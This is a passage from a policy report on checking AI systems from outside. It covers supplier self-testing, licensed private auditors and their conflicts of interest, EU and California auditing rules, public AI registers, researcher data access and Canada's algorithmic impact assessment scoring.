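**The supplier may have chosen flattering settings.** The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes a process in which the user designs the report, then runs the tests it requires. A supplier could include only the error rate that looks good. Moonshot lets users change the program that evaluates the answers, which may be another language model. If 8% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and that program misses half of them, the report counts 96% as safe. IMDA also lets companies lower their threshold after testing if they can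 justify it, for instance because they have added another safeguard.

The authority could deal with most of this by prescribing the dataset, the judge, the number of runs and the threshold. Singapore has moved in that direction by proposing an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. But the 2025 pilot showed that a standard set of questions may have little to do with what a particular application does. The authority could therefore require a fixed core of tests and let each company add its own. It would also need to hold back some questions to guard against contamination.

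Reruns help with all of these problems, provided the authority tests the product on sale and chooses the settings itself. They also bring back the need for public testers, but far fewer of them, because rerunning a random one in twenty reports gives every supplier a reason to be honest. EU market surveillance authorities can already demand the documents and test data that a rerun would need. AI Verify is voluntary, and a company that dislikes its results can choose not to publish them.

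### When the official tool is wrong

A shared tool spreads its mistakes to everyone who uses it. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, looked for such mistakes on behalf of the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. They compared a limited sample of guidance, questionnaires and software, mainly from governments and international bodies, with academic research from 2017 to 2023 on measures of fairness and explainability. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found unsuitable for the purpose. That is seven tools out of 18, based on the total Kate Kaye gave when interviewed for *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024).

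One of the measures is the 80% rule, which comes from American employment practice. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. The benefits system would easily pass this test, which would be falsely reassuring given the threefold gap in false positives. Counting honest and wrongful claims together, about 91% of majority applicants and 82% of minority applicants are not flagged. The second figure is 90% of the first, well above the 80% threshold.

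The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a system's output. Researchers doubt that they work well on complex models, so an official who asks why the system flagged a claim could get a neat chart that shows the wrong reason.

The sample was small, and the 38% figure counts a document that merely mentions SHAP the same as software that runs it, so it is not an error rate for official tools. But government publication clearly did not guarantee quality, and the study found at least 12 more items with such measures in a catalogue run by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. Kaye also criticised AI Verify for having at some point incorporated an IBM method based on the 80% rule. The eight fairness metrics now listed for Toolkit 2.0 compare error rates instead, but SHAP remains among its explainability tests.

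Kaye's wider concern was that governments rely on technology companies to tell them how to measure those companies' products. Singapore consulted Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among other firms, on AI Verify. These firms know how the systems work, but they also benefit from tests that their products pass. Open code at least lets outsiders look for bias in the companies' favour. *Inspect Evals*, Generality Labs' collection of tests for Inspect, began with help from the UK institute. Its maintainers ask anyone who finds a faulty test to upload the logs that demonstrate the problem, so that they can judge how serious it is.

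## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

Checking companies' own tests requires people the companies do not control, and governments have trouble hiring them. A third group would give this work to private firms. The state would decide who may audit, approve the standards auditors use, and revoke the licences of firms that audit badly. Private accountants already check listed companies' accounts on roughly these terms.

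One argument for private auditors is that they can pay staff more than government agencies can and expand faster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want to stop relying on companies "grading their own homework" without relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and the proposal would increase demand for that work.

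Some private auditing capacity already exists. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems can be trusted, and values that market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. But independent firms make up a relatively small part of it, and few of them could test a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating the safety of such models, including the staff of government institutes.

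The claim that private auditors can grow faster is mostly extrapolated from other industries. Financial auditing has become a market worth more than $110 billion, according to *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023). Mökander dates its modern history to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. The profession grew after the law had created demand for audits.

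### Regulatory markets

Whittlestone and Jack Clark had earlier argued for monitoring by the state. Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, go further in their proposal for "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to write the detailed rules for achieving it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would also inspect it. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

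For the benefits system in the earlier example, the government might require that honest minority applicants be no more than 1.2 times as likely as others to be flagged. One private regulator might demand a test every three months, while another might monitor live decisions. They would compete on cost, but both would have to deliver the same result, which officials could check within a year by having a sample of claims investigated.

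Rare disasters are harder to handle this way. Suppose the government tolerates a 0.1% annual risk of a catastrophic failure, and a lax private regulator lets its clients run a risk of 1%. After five years, there is a 95% chance that nothing has gone wrong, so the lax regulator's record will probably look as good as a strict one's. The lax regulator may also have won more clients by being cheaper. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, and it would need its own experts to do that.

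### What the state would have to build

A licence tells the public little unless somebody checks that the holder is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier and specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" to oversee it, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The overseer would be a non-profit body, so it could pay staff more than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. It could fine auditors, revoke their credentials, and inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

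The British government is starting with a professional code. It considered having UKAS, the national accreditation service, assess auditing firms, but few standards exist on which accredited firms could base a certificate, as ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector* reports. The government therefore convened a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and then to develop a professional certification or registration scheme that may begin with AI auditors. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. An auditor who breaks a voluntary code can keep working unless customers or the law require certification.

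UKAS is separately developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The benefits agency would not learn from such a certificate how often its system wrongly flags honest people.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive safety standards in existing regulation, which generally requires a developer only to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor can confirm that the developer follows its policy, but the policy may be weak. Better standards are hard to write because AI changes within months and standards bodies usually take years. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the general goals fixed and letting auditors revise their methods.

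Auditors also need access to information. The law firm Burges Salmon warns in its summary of the British plan that companies without clear guidance may withhold information to be safe, and the consortium is working out what auditors need to see. Auditors can protect a company's secrets by working on its premises or on monitored devices, and by dividing the most sensitive material among several people. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

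Liability is a problem for auditors because they are much smaller than the companies they examine. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report might sue the auditor, and auditors who fear such lawsuits could turn down the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. They want this protection to be narrow enough that people harmed by an audited system can still hold the developer or the auditor responsible. They also warn against giving developers broad immunity in return for shallow audits.

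### Four levels of assurance

A model described as "audited" may have been tested for three weeks or inspected for years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The lowest depends mainly on black-box access, where the auditor can send the system inputs and read its outputs. The third requires white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's internal parameters and computations.

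| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment; differences between the documents and actual practice |
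| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to internals, records of decisions, interviews with staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply chain |
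| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The largest gap is between levels 2 and 3. At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, the auditor gathers direct evidence and can catch a company that has published only its favourable test results. But the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A regulator who suspects that a developer is hiding a model would learn little from an audit at either level.

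Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought that with large investments soon, level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by the end of that year. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain.

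Even an audit at a high level goes out of date, because developers keep changing their systems. Under the proposal, each certificate would therefore list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes.

### Notified bodies and external evaluators in the EU

Europe already licenses private assessors for other products. Notified bodies examine medical devices, for example, and the AI Act has them assess some AI systems too. The manufacturer usually chooses the notified body and pays its fee.

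To avoid a shortage of assessors, the European Union changed the rules this summer. Bodies already approved under certain product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their existing approval covered specified requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can submit a single application under both laws where the product law allows it. But the requirements for AI in these products apply only from 2 August 2028, about six months after the 18-month period ends. Whether there are enough assessors by then will depend on how quickly national authorities process the applications.

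The amended Act also clarifies that a product does not need a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. Where product law allows manufacturers to assess themselves, they may still do so, but only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so auditors have less to audit against, but they could also gain customers among manufacturers that cannot yet assess themselves. The European Commission is responsible for assessing systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment before sale.

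Frontier developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not, according to Brundage and colleagues.

The AI Office is still deciding who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited specialists to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and how expert evaluators should be. Until the Office decides, a developer could try to avoid an evaluation by arguing that nobody suitable was available, or seek an easy one by choosing a friendly evaluator.

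### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, began as something close to a regulatory market. Under the 2025 version, according to the law firm Pillsbury, private organisations designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some civil claims.

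The final law drops that defence. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Developers thus have less reason to seek an audit, but a negligent developer cannot escape liability just by holding a lenient certificate.

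The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must first register with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registration is more like joining a list than passing an exam. Auditors must describe their procedures, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims of accuracy. In their reports, they must disclose what they could not assess and any important gaps in access. They must also keep the evidence for at least ten years. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

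Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. An earlier draft of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way. Someone who hopes to work for the company could therefore write a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

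The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told legislators that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. The final law does not fully address this objection, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

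Neither law requires anyone to get an audit, though New York City requires one of employers that use certain hiring software. Both laws let the audited company pay the auditor. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again may still favor the company.

### Do auditors serve those who pay them?

The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private environmental auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's regulator. They randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated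 some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

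The experiment strongly supports the objection, but it does not show that changing who pays the auditor would be enough. It also changed who chose the auditor, whether anyone checked the auditor's work and what auditors earned for accuracy, so the result cannot be attributed to any one change. Pollution is also easier to check than AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney against the same limit. A second AI auditor would need access to the same version of the model and may have no agreed limit to apply.

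Financial auditing relies mainly on inspection. American listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Enron reforms an oversight board has inspected the auditors' work. The amount of inspection this approach needs may depend on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Suppose an AI auditor would lose $4 million in future fees from a client by reporting a serious fault, and $20 million in future fees from all its clients by losing its licence. If the oversight body repeats one audit in ten and always catches a false report when it does, hiding the fault costs the auditor $2 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting it. The body would have to repeat more than one audit in five to make hiding the fault cost more. If nearly all the auditor's income came from this one client, the licence would be worth little more than $4 million, and the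 body would have to repeat almost every audit.

For this reason, rules in other fields limit how much an auditor may earn from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There are too few such developers for many auditors to manage this, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher. They also suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they examine and perhaps sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

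Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a new way to pay auditors, because they consider the evidence limited. Insurers could pay, and they would want to know the real risk because their own money is at stake. But an insurer cares about harm only up to the limit of its policy, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. The money could also come from a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator.

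The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help to finance them with fees from AI companies. A developer could then neither pick a lenient auditor nor threaten to replace a strict one. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. However, the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company might put pressure on whoever assigns the auditors.

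The fees would also be optional, because a developer with something to hide could decline to join, whereas Gujarat's factories could not opt out of being audited. The government could encourage developers to join by buying AI only from those that have passed an audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for public purchasing, especially in health and defence. This would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government.

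## The case for public registers and access for outside investigators

An auditor answers the question that a regulator or client has asked. In the benefits example, the auditor compared error rates between ethnic groups because the law forbids ethnic discrimination. Suppose the system also tends to flag people who have moved twice in a year, so women who have fled to a shelter wait six extra weeks for housing support. The audit would miss this because nobody thought to compare women in shelters with other applicants, but a shelter worker might notice it after a few clients. Some people therefore want the state to publish which AI systems are in use, and to protect the journalists, academics and affected people who examine them.

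Outsiders have found serious faults in AI systems before. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites early studies of face recognition and of software that scores criminal defendants, which led to public campaigns and sometimes to changes in the systems. It adds that many audits hold nobody to account. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that secrecy made the harm worse in several scandals, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people false debts. These well-known cases don't show how many harms outsiders never notice.

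### Many tools for testing, few for finding harm

Ojewale and colleagues studied the tools available to auditors. Between August 2022 and September 2023 they collected 390 tools, including checklists and guidebooks as well as software. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They then sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit.

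| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Decide which systems to examine and what harm to look for | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Settle the principles or requirements to audit against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through a channel that the system's operator controls | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently, for instance from volunteers | 42 |
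| Performance analysis | Measure accuracy and fairness, or explain outputs | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider public | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for something to change | 13 |

The figures add up to 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. The survey gives slightly higher figures elsewhere, but the pattern is the same. Standards and performance analysis account for 300 tools, compared with 58 for discovering harm, communicating results and advocacy combined. Of the standards tools, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% include any code or data.

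Auditors outside a company often don't know where AI is in use, and several of those interviewed wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their systems, including model versions, expected users and past audit results. Difficulty getting data was one of the most common complaints. One auditor at a civil society group said companies mostly let in people who are "willing to say nice things". Companies built three-quarters of the transparency tools, so they controlled what auditors could see through them.

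Auditors can instead collect data themselves, for example with a scraper, a program that copies information from web pages. But scrapers break whenever a site changes. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, and the survey found no tool made for that. It also found no public collection of audit reports where an investigator could check whether someone had already examined a system.

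A count of tools is only a rough guide to what is missing, because one good database of AI incidents may serve everybody, while another statement of principles would add little to the 75 already counted. Ojewale and colleagues searched mainly in English, recruited many interviewees through their own contacts, and held 22 of their 27 interviews in North America and the other five in Europe. Their data also predate much of today's software for testing chatbots, including Inspect and Moonshot. Both are evaluation tools, which suggests that the imbalance persists. More recent research has examined one remedy that the interviewees wanted, a public list of systems.

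### What a register entry contains

A register is an official list of AI systems in use or on sale, with standard information about each. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in 2020, and a 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI counted 69 active ones worldwide, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026). Most registers list only systems that public bodies use. The EU database will also cover private companies' high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants.

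| Register | Systems covered | Main contents of an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | High-risk uses in Annex III, plus systems that providers consider exempt | Provider, purpose, inputs, basic logic, status, countries, declaration of conformity | High-risk rules for these uses start in December 2027 |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Government tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public | Purpose, data, performance, fairness checks, steps to reduce risk | 133 in mid-2026 |
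| Dutch Algorithm Register | Algorithms used by public bodies, including simpler ones than AI | Purpose, legal basis, data sources, risks | 1,450 in June 2026 |
| Canadian federal register | Federal AI systems, except AI embedded in low-risk commercial products | Description, users, status, developer, data sources, expected results | 409 in November 2025 |

The UK's scope comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes what the records contain. The Canadian exclusion appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

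The shelter worker could learn from a Dutch-style register entry that the system exists, which agency runs it and whether it uses address records. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a guide for people who advise the public, recommends this kind of search on behalf of a client. A journalist could compare the register with government contracts and ask about systems that appear only in the contracts. A regulator could use the entry to decide which files to demand. None of them could calculate the false positive rate from the entry alone, because it contains no individual decisions.

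In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) studied 8,368 records from 17 sources, most of them national registers, and checked which of 23 kinds of information each source requested. Every source gave a system's name and the organisation responsible, but only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal. Only the French and US registers had fields for outside evaluation, and only the French and Dutch ones had fields for the legal basis. Das and Guha counted only the Dutch and US registers as requesting information about risks, which seems too strict, since UK records cover ways of reducing risk.

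Asking for more information does not guarantee getting it. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information, the most of any, but on average its records contained only 55% of them. Singapore's covered eight, and its records contained all of them.

In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promised a register that would explain how each model was trained and how officials looked for bias. For the first version, published in November 2025, officials compiled information the government already had and asked departments to verify it. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. The fields they list include none for bias or for how the model was trained, and about a quarter of the entries did not specify their data. The entries also rarely described how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what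 they do when it is wrong.

One entry in the Government of Canada's register covers software that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers "when certain criteria are met", but it includes nothing about how uncertain such checks can be. Someone whose documents the software rejected would learn little from the entry about whether to suspect a mistake. In June 2026, the government was drafting a second version of the register, due by the end of the year.

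The EU made part of its database less informative this summer. A provider can decide that a system in a sensitive field is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still register it. The original law required the entry to summarise the grounds for the exemption and list the countries where the system was available. The EU deleted both requirements to reduce costs, arguing that these systems pose no significant risk. An authority can still request the provider's full assessment, but a researcher who suspects that an exemption was wrongly claimed can now see only which condition the provider relies on, not its reasoning. The authority may also have to find out for itself whether the system is available in its country.

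Registers also need to keep earlier versions of their entries. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* cites a finding that two German registers neither required entries to be updated nor kept earlier versions. If the benefits agency changed its system in March and overwrote the entry, someone wrongly flagged in January could no longer see how the agency had described the system at the time.

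### How complete the registers are

A missing entry can mean that an organisation uses no AI, that its systems fall outside the register's scope, or that it hasn't reported them. In June 2026, Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 69 entries from Amsterdam and 28 from Rotterdam. Maastricht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. Readers cannot tell whether Maastricht has no algorithms or has not listed them. The government could settle the question by requiring every public body to register its systems or sign a statement that it has none.

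Official checks have found large gaps in government AI registers. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it reviewed. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch register listed only about 5% of the central government AI systems the court had counted. The register has since grown from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, but nobody knows how many it should have.

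The Dutch government and its data protection authority, which coordinates supervision of algorithms, disagree about whether to make registration mandatory for government bodies. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) called for mandatory registration. The responsible minister replied two months later, in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that a legal duty was not yet appropriate. The minister relied on agreements with departments and a planned auditing framework, and asked the central government's auditors to test whether entries were accurate and complete.

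The UK's experience suggests that making records mandatory helps. The UK published its recording standard in 2021 but had only 59 records by May 2025. It had added 53 of those in the previous 12 months, after making them mandatory for central government, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government then published records for every tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This excluded the public bodies attached to those departments, and it relied on departments to find their own tools.

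In Canada, only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. Some of the others may use no AI within the register's scope, but an outsider can't tell which.

Comparing lists can expose omissions. Das and Guha tried to match the 133 UK records with 135 British cases in Public Sector Tech Watch, a Europe-wide collection, and could confirm only six systems in both. They warn that the lists use different definitions and that their matching probably missed some pairs. Even so, an investigator who relied on either list alone would miss many systems.

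### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

To find out whether a system harms people, outsiders need data about what it does. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers request such data directly from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask for information that is already public on the service, such as posts and share counts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing this kind of access.

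Vetted researchers can also obtain internal data, such as records of which posts a recommendation system showed to teenagers. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, including harm to fundamental rights or to public health. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and has to:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests;
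- disclose who funds the work;
- show that the data are necessary and will be secure;
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Its request must include another way to meet the order, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025, so it has not been in use for long.

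The conditions exclude many of the people this approach is meant to help. A reporter at a commercial newspaper will probably not qualify as a vetted researcher, and a shelter worker certainly will not. The law also does not cover the benefits system, which is not part of a large platform. The AI Act gives outside researchers no equivalent right, so they would have to try freedom of information requests.

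Official access also reveals the researcher's plans to the company. Interviewees told Ojewale and colleagues that having to declare a test's purpose in advance could compromise the test. The EU's procedure, created after those interviews, has the same weakness because the company sees what data the researcher wants. One journalist thought inside access could be "a trap" and preferred to study outputs, because those are what affect people. Official access and outside study of outputs work best together. If volunteers' browsers record far more gambling adverts than the company's data contain, the researcher has reason to distrust the company's data.

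### Legal protection for outside testers

Collecting data independently can be legally risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its political adverts with Ad Observer, a browser tool that volunteers used to share the adverts they saw. Facebook suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to do so. It dropped this claim after the FTC called it inaccurate.

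In the United States, testers worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. It has no clear exemption for public-interest research. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool was "insane", and that an exemption would help more than the access the EU was promising.

The risk of prosecution has fallen somewhat. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly, but left open whether breaking a website's written rules can count as unauthorised access. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns finding security flaws, so someone who creates fake profiles to test whether a job site shows women worse jobs cannot be sure it covers her. It also does not stop the company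 from suing her.

Supporters of outside testing want a "safe harbour", a rule that protects anyone who tests in good faith. It would have to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses her account can't finish the test. In 2024 hundreds of researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise both protections. The main argument for putting them into law is that a company can withdraw a promise when the findings become embarrassing.

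The law would also need a way to tell whether a tester is acting in good faith, since a data thief can claim to be a researcher. It could require testers to take no more personal data than they need, avoid damaging the service and report dangerous faults privately before making them public. A tester could also file a plan with the regulator before starting, and the regulator could keep it secret from the company until the test was over. A court could then compare the plan with what the tester did. But filing a plan would suit a university better than a gig worker who notices that an app has started underpaying her, so the law should not make it a condition of protection.

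### Trade secrets, gaming, security and privacy

Companies and agencies have legitimate reasons to keep some information from the public. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold details that could endanger people, hamper law enforcement, damage commercial interests or help people game a system. An agency could also use such broad exemptions to hide an embarrassing error rate. This would be harder if the register marked each omission and gave the reason, and a regulator could read the full version.

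Trade secrets mostly justify restricting how people get access. The supplier of the benefits system may have a valuable secret in its code, but not in the fact that the system uses address records or wrongly flags 15% of honest minority applicants. The state can therefore use tiered access. Everyone could see the system's purpose, inputs and error rates. Vetted researchers could study individual decisions in a secure room, and only the regulator could demand the code.

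**Gaming** is harder to rule out. If the register showed that two changes of address trigger a flag, some dishonest applicants would conceal a move. But the women in the shelter need to know this to explain why the system was wrong about them. The agency could publish the factors without the exact thresholds, and tell each flagged person why she was flagged. Publishing the factors may also do less harm than the agency fears, because a factor that dishonest people can easily hide is weak evidence of fraud.

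Security concerns can justify delaying publication. Suppose a tester finds that a hospital's chatbot reveals other patients' records. She could tell the hospital and the regulator at once, and publish the method after 90 days. A fixed date matters because the hospital could otherwise keep asking for more time. Evidence of bias rarely needs such a delay, since a table of error rates does not help anyone attack the system.

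Police and border agencies get the widest exemption in the EU. Their high-risk systems are listed in a section of the database that the public cannot see, although these systems can have severe effects and the people affected may never learn about them. Canada has been more open, and its public register includes a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues report that, according to the register, this tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. A government can evidently disclose that such a system exists, what it is for and what data it uses while keeping its search rules secret.

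Privacy limits what even honest investigators should receive. If a village has three minority applicants and the register reports that the system flagged one of them, neighbours may guess who it was. Agencies can combine the figures for small places before publishing them, but this may hide a problem that exists in only one place. Vetted researchers could look for it in the detailed records, under the same duty of confidentiality as the agency's staff. The feeds that volunteers donate also contain posts by friends who never agreed to take part. A collection tool can reduce the risk to these friends by deleting everything except adverts before the data leave the volunteer's computer.

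## Can regulators rely on organisations' own risk assessments?

Registers and audits both depend heavily on what an organisation has written about its own system. Some governments require the organisation to assess the system's risks in a set form, and its answers may determine which legal duties apply. This is cheap for the state, because the people who know the system do the work. But they also have an interest in the result, since an answer that makes the system look risky can bring them more duties.

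### How Canada turns answers into duties

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026. Points for the risk answers add up to a raw impact score.

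Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example were a Canadian federal department, and its answers about the screening system earned these points:

| Risk area | Maximum | Agency's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including who its clients are | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **88** |

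The mitigation answers are scored separately, out of 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from its raw score. The agency has 60 points, or 78%, so its score stays at 88 out of 169. That is 52%, which puts the system at Level III.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
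| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the rules on outside review. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, sets out those on decisions and approval. The draft amendments, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirements for a human decision and senior approval at Levels III and IV. They also required an individual explanation for people refused a benefit at Level II and above.

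### Moving down a level

The agency is close to two thresholds, and a small change in its answers would take it across either one.

Suppose it reports two more safeguards worth one point each, such as consulting a tenants' group and keeping a log of complaints. These raise its mitigation score to 62, or 81%, so it can now deduct 15%, or more than 13 points, from its raw score. The result is 74.8 points, or 44%, which is Level II.

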